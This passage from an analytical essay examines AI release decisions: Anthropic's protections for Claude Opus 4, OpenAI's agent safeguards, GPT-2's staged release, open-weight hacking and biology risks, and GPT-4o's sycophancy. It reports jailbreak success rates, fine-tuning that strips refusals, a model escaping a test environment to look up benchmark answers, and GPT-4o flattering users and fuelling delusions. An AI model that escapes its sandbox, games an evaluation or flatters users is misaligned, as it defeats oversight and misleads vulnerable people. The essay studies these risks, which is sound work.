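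None of these tests measured whether someone could do the laboratory work. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on skill matters and used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from test scores. It concluded that it could not rule out the need for the stronger protections and applied them to Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary protections.

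Test results were only part of the reason Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put these protections on its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to improve them through use.

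### What the protections covered and cost

Anthropic added safeguard classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. It also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting the model to give a class of dangerous answers. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers, subject to manual vetting. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

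Anthropic deliberately did not design the protections to stop jailbreaks that work only for isolated questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It reasoned in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that an amateur attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on making sustained help hard to get. It admitted that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model, and that its protection against this was weaker.

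An earlier version of the classifiers, built to block questions about chemical weapons, had done well in a public contest. Of 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, only four got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The classifiers that Anthropic used for Opus 4 were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless questions by mistake, so they may have been easier to get past.

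Even so, Anthropic expected that a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. That is a surprisingly large gap for a safeguard against catastrophe. It matters less if an attacker does need help for months and if jailbreaks make the answers worse, as most of those found in testing did, but more if a single afternoon of help is enough.

The effect on users is harder to measure. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained its classifiers on variations of known jailbreaks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, while the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Losing a fifth of such answers would be a nuisance for a biology student, but these were test questions, and Anthropic expected false positives to affect only a narrow range of real traffic. The classifiers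 also needed what the company called moderate extra computing power.

Anthropic defended this level of protection by rejecting "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose costs would be disproportionate to their benefits. Anthropic also said in the same report that nobody can put a well-grounded number on the risk. These positions are difficult to reconcile, because judging a cost disproportionate requires at least a rough idea of the harm it would prevent. A break-even figure like the one in the invented example would have helped readers see what Anthropic was assuming.

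### ChatGPT agent two months later

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks online. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could. The company reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements could cross it even if each one looked minor, which is the "boiling frog" problem with marginal risk.

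OpenAI's trial with novices was quite different from Anthropic's. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes on making the poison abrin or anthrax. They used the agent for one quiz and only search engines and similar resources for the other.

| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

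The agent made no large difference, but OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large one. Participants used a version of the product intended for release, whereas Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its trial. The quizzes are therefore better evidence about the product with its safeguards than about what the underlying model could do.

Other testers were more worried. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven outside experts thought it could help graduate students considerably, but that its errors could still set a fairly experienced person back by months.

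OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with high-risk biology that also has good uses, such as vaccine work. A monitor also checked every conversation. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught about 84 percent of the dangerous material, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses, and was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. Until that programme opened, vaccine researchers would have had to work without the detailed help.

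*Risky Business*, from the nuclear and biological security organisation NTI, praises the decision to classify the agent as "High" without definitive evidence as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, is more critical. It points out that o3, released in April, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not help novices too. The Commission's guidance calls for similar measures in similar cases, so if the agent's abilities justified precaution, OpenAI should have either treated o3 the same way or explained the difference to its users.

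The precautionary treatment soon became routine. OpenAI applied it to one of its next models, and the *GPT-5* system card describes the decision in almost the same words. A year later, the *GPT-5.6 August update* reports that OpenAI was still treating new models as "High" in biology and chemistry, and by then also in cybersecurity.

### Safeguards or withholding

Both companies released their models to the public but kept certain answers from ordinary users, and both planned exceptions for people they had vetted. Withholding the model was the fallback if the safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from around the time of the launch, describes policies like Anthropic's as a company's promise to hold back a model it finds too risky until it has sufficient protections.

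Lawyers who want governments to apply the precautionary principle to AI tend to be worried about a larger danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law requires states to regulate AI because it might threaten human survival. The paper compares AI with climate change, and quotes a diplomat from Vanuatu who told negotiators in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Scientists disagree about whether AI poses such a threat, but under the Rio wording their disagreement is no reason to wait.

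The paper also relies on court decisions. An international tribunal on the law of the sea has held that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". In a case about electronic cigarettes, an EU court required public authorities to act once they have serious scientific information about possible health risks from a relatively new product. These precedents make a fairly good case for taking some action on a model like Opus 4, but a much weaker one for keeping it off the market, since a state can meet a duty to take appropriate measures by requiring filters. The paper also acknowledges that it is unsettled whether the principle binds states outside environmental law.

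Opponents object to acting on speculation at all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complaining that a proposed California safety law would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Others the paper cites, including Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin in a 2019 report, argue that precaution holds back useful technology. The complaint about speculation has some force against scenarios with no tested mechanism, but less against the Opus 4 decision, which followed a measured rise in test scores and restricted a small part of what the model could do. The complaint about lost benefits is an argument about proportionality, which the Commission's version of the principle already requires officials to consider.

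Under every version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty was no excuse for releasing Opus 4 with the old protections if better ones were available at a reasonable cost. The principle does not give a clear answer on whether the better protections were enough. A strict reader of Wingspread would have withheld the model, since Anthropic could not show either that it was below the threshold or that the filters would always work.

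The case for withholding under Gardiner's rule is also stronger here than in the invented example. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time, and its tests had cleared that model for ordinary protections. Customers without Opus 4 would have lost only the difference between the two models, which may have been small for many of them but was probably larger for people doing long, difficult programming work. The filters burden users less than withholding the model would, so Steel's efficiency test would still favour them if their protection is adequate. The principle does not settle whether protection is adequate when there is a public jailbreak on one day in five to ten.

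Another approach is to calculate the answer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release as a game between an attacker and a defender. A public release gives both the newest model, while an early release to defenders leaves the attacker one generation behind. Across five models, beginning with GPT-4o, the paper finds that the benefit of this head start depends on the gap in ability between one model and the next, rather than on how capable the newest model is. It repeats the calculation 150 times for each step from one model to the next, with different values for the uncertain inputs, and reports how often the head start is the better option. This works when people can give plausible ranges for how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. In May 2025, Anthropic did not think anyone could confidently give such ranges for a biological attack.

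## GPT-2, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the release of model weights

Anthropic could keep retraining its filters after launching Claude Opus 4 because every request still passed through its own systems. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards or choose who has access. An age gate fails too, because it is part of the website, not the weights.

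Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, but more training can undo that change. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded one of OpenAI's open models for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities.

A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to deal with the harm beforehand. It can release the model in stages and stop if an early stage goes badly, or it can try to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights.

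### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. GPT-2 had learned from about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, including a news story about unicorns that spoke English. In February OpenAI published the smallest of four versions and withheld the other three, the training data and the training code.

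| Month in 2019 | Version released | Parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) |
|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. These rely on the same fluency as the harmless uses. The company admitted it was unsure about its decision. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to gain time for discussion.

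Before each step, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available. It watched online forums for signs of misuse. It also let four outside research groups study the full model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University tested how convincing readers found the model's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its text, and those at the University of Oregon worked on measuring the model's biases.

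Cornell's readers gave the medium version's text an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the large version and 6.91 for the full version. OpenAI treated the small increase between the large and full versions as a reason to publish the full model. Middlebury's result was less reassuring. The centre trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

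OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full GPT-2 model's text, but the company considered that too unreliable for the detector to be used alone. Suppose a machine wrote 1 percent of a million posts, and a detector misclassified 5 percent of the machine's posts and 5 percent of the human ones. It would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 human ones.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and released the full version. By then, withholding it could not achieve much, because Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, had published their own model of the same size in August, two days after the third step. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI.

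Some researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Journalists had tried the model before its announcement and wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, while most scientists could not check the claims. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce the work. There was no visible surge in machine-written news in 2019, despite predictions. That may mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that GPT-2 was too weak to be useful for propaganda, and the release provided no way to tell which explanation was correct.

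### What staging can reveal

Staged release works best for effects that appear quickly and that somebody is measuring, such as readers' trust in a text, and much worse for finding people who hide what they are doing. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments and submitted them to a US government website collecting comments on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew them, which a real manipulator would not have done. About a week later OpenAI stated that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

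Nine months is also too short to observe a slow harm, such as people losing trust in online reviews or students never learning to write. By the time anyone could measure such a change, several newer models would be in use, and it would be hard to say which had caused it.

Some harms depend on abilities that only the full model has. Testing a weaker version reveals little about these harms and may be falsely reassuring. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by privately giving its partners the full model. The partners' tests were probably more informative than watching how the public used the smaller versions.

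More recently, developers have staged open releases by offering a hosted version first. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. The company initially gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights to complete its safety work.

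The weights were public by late September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested them for Anthropic (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted models. But the result fits what OpenAI found when it attacked its own open model. The delay may have given Z.ai's partners time to repair software, but it did not produce a lasting safeguard.

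### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, took the other approach when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training.

During that training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer gives a model problems and rewards it for solving them. Moonshot removed both the text and the security tasks before the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

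It then measured the effect on real, recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. To succeed, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from Moonshot's tests:

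| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. The test may also understate the difference, because the unfiltered version scores over 90 percent on it. Still, an attacker can rerun a model that fails one time in five, or try it on another flaw.

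Ordinary programming skill accounts for much of what remained. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space meant for 64 characters and never checks the length. A programmer who wants to fix this has to read the code, notice that a longer name would overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and write an input that makes the program crash. An attacker has to take the same three steps and then choose the overflowing text so that the program does something useful to him instead of crashing. This last step takes specialised knowledge, but also a lot of patient debugging, which developers train coding models to do.

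Z.ai described GLM-5.3's hacking skills as "emergent". *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had only scaled up the later training of an unchanged base model. Moonshot's comparison is better evidence because Moonshot trained two versions of one model and removed the security material from only one.

Even so, Moonshot removed security material only from the later stages of training, so Kimi K3 kept whatever it had learned earlier. Moonshot did not test how a model would perform if it had never read anything about security. Removing the material from all stages might reduce the score further. It would also give programmers a model that knew less about writing secure code, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power could train it on public security material again.

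According to Maier, Moonshot defended the release by saying that it did not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those closed models come with filters and account bans, so a slightly weaker model without filters could still do harm. Other open models are a better baseline for marginal risk, and DeepSeek's already did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

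An outside test was less reassuring. AISI tests whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself, moving from machine to machine through a simulated company network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new networks, and that no open model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. So K3.1 Pro may have added little to people's ability to exploit a single flaw, but considerably more to their ability to attack a whole network.

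AISI published this result on December 8, about a month after the weights came out. Its test of the earlier Kimi K3 had been quicker. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed that model's hacking skills before its weights were released, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had eleven days between the hosted launch and the planned release of the weights. In August, Constantin reports, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a longer trial had revealed that behaviour in July, Moonshot could still have held the weights back.

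### Removing knowledge of biological threats

Removal has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without the text about dangerous biology, which they had removed.

The filter's first stage searched documents for a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as dangerous. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the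 main training data.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless, but someone who can answer them probably knows things that would help with a weapon. The filtered models did poorly on them and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker with the weights might, by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps. That difference makes sense because these safeguards suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model would have to learn it for the first time.

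The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt or a search tool found it. Circuit breaking, a second technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. None of the combinations of the two techniques withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing documents. Filtering therefore protects better against a novice who does not know what to look for than against someone who has already collected the right papers and wants help understanding them.

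The result also may not carry over fully to current models. The models tested were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from neighbouring science. The researchers also tested for damage to unrelated abilities, but those tests did not measure what a virologist who needs the removed material would lose.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before the release, the company asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology.

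To find out, Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker with a technical team's skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems, including laboratory protocols that another model had altered to contain mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles.

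The altered model beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but did worse on the company's other biology tests and on hacking. Since OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its safety group concluded that gpt-oss was below "High" too. The altered model was slightly better at biology than most open rivals, but OpenAI had not given the rivals the same extra training, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

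This is a better way to test open weights than counting how often the released version refuses. But it depends heavily on the baseline. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, as the blog AI Lab Watch had suggested a few weeks earlier, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss as well. The tests also used the best training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and the published weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

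OpenAI also filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. To judge the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had received the full amount, and found that the two were about equally skilled in biology. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a fact that appears in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty after the cut. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every relevant document and accepted that they would lose harmless ones.

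### Harms that training can separate

These experiments suggest that a developer can separate a harm in training if it depends on specialised facts that other tasks rarely need and that a model cannot easily infer. Some knowledge about biological weapons fits that description, but hacking does not because most of the skill comes from general programming.

How much training data an attacker needs to restore the ability also matters. In *Deep Ignorance*, hundreds of millions of tokens were not enough. The ability to generate images is probably easier to restore, since abusers already customise open image models with their own pictures.

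Tendencies such as flattery or abusive language are even harder to isolate, because they appear throughout ordinary human writing rather than in a small set of documents. GPT-2's harms were of this general kind, since nobody could have removed its ability to write fake news stories without also removing its ability to write real ones.

### Open models and the closed frontier

People who want open weights have good reasons. AISI points out that a hospital or company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Open models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with the open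 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Privacy, adaptability and low prices are equally useful to criminals.

The danger added by an open release depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on general tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for hacking. AISI also measured the gap in hacking, using its own tasks and simulated networks.

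| Source | Ability | Leading open model tested | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models in hacking ability, and its December test of K3.1 Pro suggested that the gap had broadly held since July. A few months is enough time to fix some urgent flaws if defenders get the closed models first, but not to replace the old software in hospitals and power stations. If the gap stays about this size, withholding one open model delays the spread of an ability by months at most, unless the other developers withhold theirs too.

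Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the danger had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and he saw little public evidence of a major change. He wrote that even if Anthropic's most capable hacking model of the spring had leaked, attacks would have increased without society falling apart. At the end of the month, after a wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted that he was nervous about it. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to, for example, get a victim to visit a malicious website.

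Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that emergency cybersecurity teams were strained. He took this as a sign that defenders were responding and the system was working, since more people and resources were going into repairing software. He expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

The wave of flaws and break-ins fits his expectation of an acceleration, but it is weaker support for his confidence that people will cope. The usual defence is to install updates promptly, and attackers may now be able to act before the updates arrive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Given the published fixes, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, so even a user who installed every update on the day it came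 out would have been exposed.

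## GPT-4o, a model that helped some users and harmed others

The people most at risk from GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, were those who chose to use it, whereas the victims of a hacking model are usually strangers to its user. GPT-4o's warm, agreeable manner comforted many users and encouraged delusions in others. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, reversed the decision after protests, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

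### Training on what users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the reward signals used to score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. For GPT-4o, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished in February 2026. People inside OpenAI credited the model with large increases in daily users.

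Training on human approval can teach a model to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, the model replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

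OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users in a staged release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. A trial that counts satisfied users is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because flattery raises the count. The full release, completed on April 25, exposed the problem within days, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

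The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises a New York Times report that an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, and that managers overrode the warning because they prioritised engagement. OpenAI's own, milder account is that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its staff's doubts.

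### Two attempts to retire the model

The restored version of GPT-4o was still sycophantic. In August 2025, while the media were reporting on users with psychotic delusions, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company gave the old model back to paying subscribers. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o was causing some users "harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

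On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. According to the Journal's report in To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they were also retiring the model because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives.

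The 0.1 percent figure understates demand for the model, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, the figure represents about 100,000 people a day by one estimate and several hundred thousand by another.

OpenAI made no immediate change to GPT-4o's programming interface. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were already building their own versions with it. This exception is hard to reconcile with the internal reason for the retirement, because the people willing to build a substitute are probably among the most attached to the model, and their versions would not automatically include ChatGPT's protections, such as reminders to take a break.

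### Lives saved and lives damaged

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said the persona she talked to made her feel understood and more confident. She feared that removing the model could lead some users to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions supporting GPT-4o.

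The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

These reports are good evidence that people had such experiences, but weak evidence of how common they are. Three hundred cases among 500 million weekly users would be fewer than one in a million, but that figure is not a reliable rate, because a support group hears only from people who recognise what happened and look for help. The share of cases involving GPT-4o is also hard to interpret. It was ChatGPT's main model for over a year, so it would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

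The favourable stories are also weak evidence. Users who want to keep a model have a reason to speak up, and Estrella cannot know whether a less flattering chatbot would also have talked him out of it. According to The Decoder, a researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27 percent of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, but that figure cannot be generalised to all the model's users.

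OpenAI has better data. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated what its users' conversations indicate in a given week. Out of every million users:

- about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- about 1,500 show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide;
- about 1,500 show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

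Some people belong to more than one group. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week.

These figures count people in distress, whom ChatGPT may have harmed, helped or not affected. They date from October 2025, when GPT-5 was the default model. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the estimates considerably, because even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones.

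At this scale, a small change in a model's behaviour can affect thousands of people. Suppose a model made matters worse for one in a hundred of the million people who discuss suicide with it each week, and better for two in a hundred. It would harm 10,000 people and help 20,000. OpenAI's published estimates could look the same if it harmed 20,000 and helped 10,000.

Finding out would require comparing what happens to similar people who use different models. OpenAI already gives different versions to different users when it tests an update, but it has mostly recorded their ratings, preferences and usage. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialised less. This does not establish that heavier use made them lonelier, since lonely people may use it more. When Cooper and colleagues submitted their paper, no study had proved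 that chatbots cause psychosis.

### Training models to be warmer

If warmth and harm are inseparable, making a model warmer should also make it less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), using five models, including a version of GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, and trained the models on the results. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

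The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions did worse, especially when the user sounded sad or had already stated a wrong answer:

| What the user's message contained | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
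| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees with the claim.

To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. The one exception was the smallest model, which scored lower on general knowledge.

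In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same public source, including a version that kept the original answers. Training on the original answers did as much damage as training on the warm rewrites, and often more. One model's score on an honesty test fell by 26 points with the original answers and by 11 with the warm ones. The researchers concluded that much of the harm came from training on conversations that did not resemble the tests.

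They then built a smaller training set that matched the tests better. Warm training on this set barely affected the models' resistance to common falsehoods, but it lowered all three models' scores on the honesty test, by 23, 9 and 13 points. That test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The researchers also tried matching the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for users' false beliefs and warm ones for emotional support. All three models were more honest with this training than with uniform warmth, and one scored 20 points higher than before any training. The results therefore only partly support the title's claim that empathy is not to blame.

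Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style comparison on larger models, which probably withstand retraining better, while Shi and colleagues tested only small ones. Most of the damage could come from retraining in small models and from warmth in large ones.

Matching the tone to the task did not remove the trade-off. The uniformly warm models had the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. Sycophancy also remained very common. Even in the model that improved most, only 9.6 percent of answers resisted it, up from 3.7 percent.

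Some of the apparent link between warmth and sycophancy comes from how researchers measure them. *FIGS* (2026) uses pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning but different conclusions. One reply tells a user that their situation feels awful, then says that promising somebody a job without a written offer did real harm. An existing scoring tool flagged this reply as sycophantic even though it disagrees with the user.

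A reply can be both sympathetic and honest. GPT-4o presents a harder problem because OpenAI trained it partly on users' preferences, and users reward agreement as well as kindness. Many of its admirers valued how well it validated their feelings. A more honest model cannot keep all of the benefit for people who want the validation itself.

### Adjusting warmth inside a model

Researchers can also look for these traits in a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A pattern in those numbers may correspond to a concept such as anger. Adding or subtracting the pattern while the model runs, which researchers call steering, changes its behaviour without retraining it.

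*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes patterns of activity inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, recorded using stories the model wrote about 171 emotions. The pattern for "loving" grew stronger just before the model answered a user, even when the answer was unwelcome. In one example, a user had decided that weeks of chest pains were nothing to worry about, and the stronger "loving" pattern did not prevent the model from frankly disagreeing with him.

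The same researchers found that these patterns affect how often the model is sycophantic. *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post about their results, reports that turning down positive emotions such as "loving" and "happy" made the model less sycophantic but also harsher, a trade-off a developer would want to avoid.

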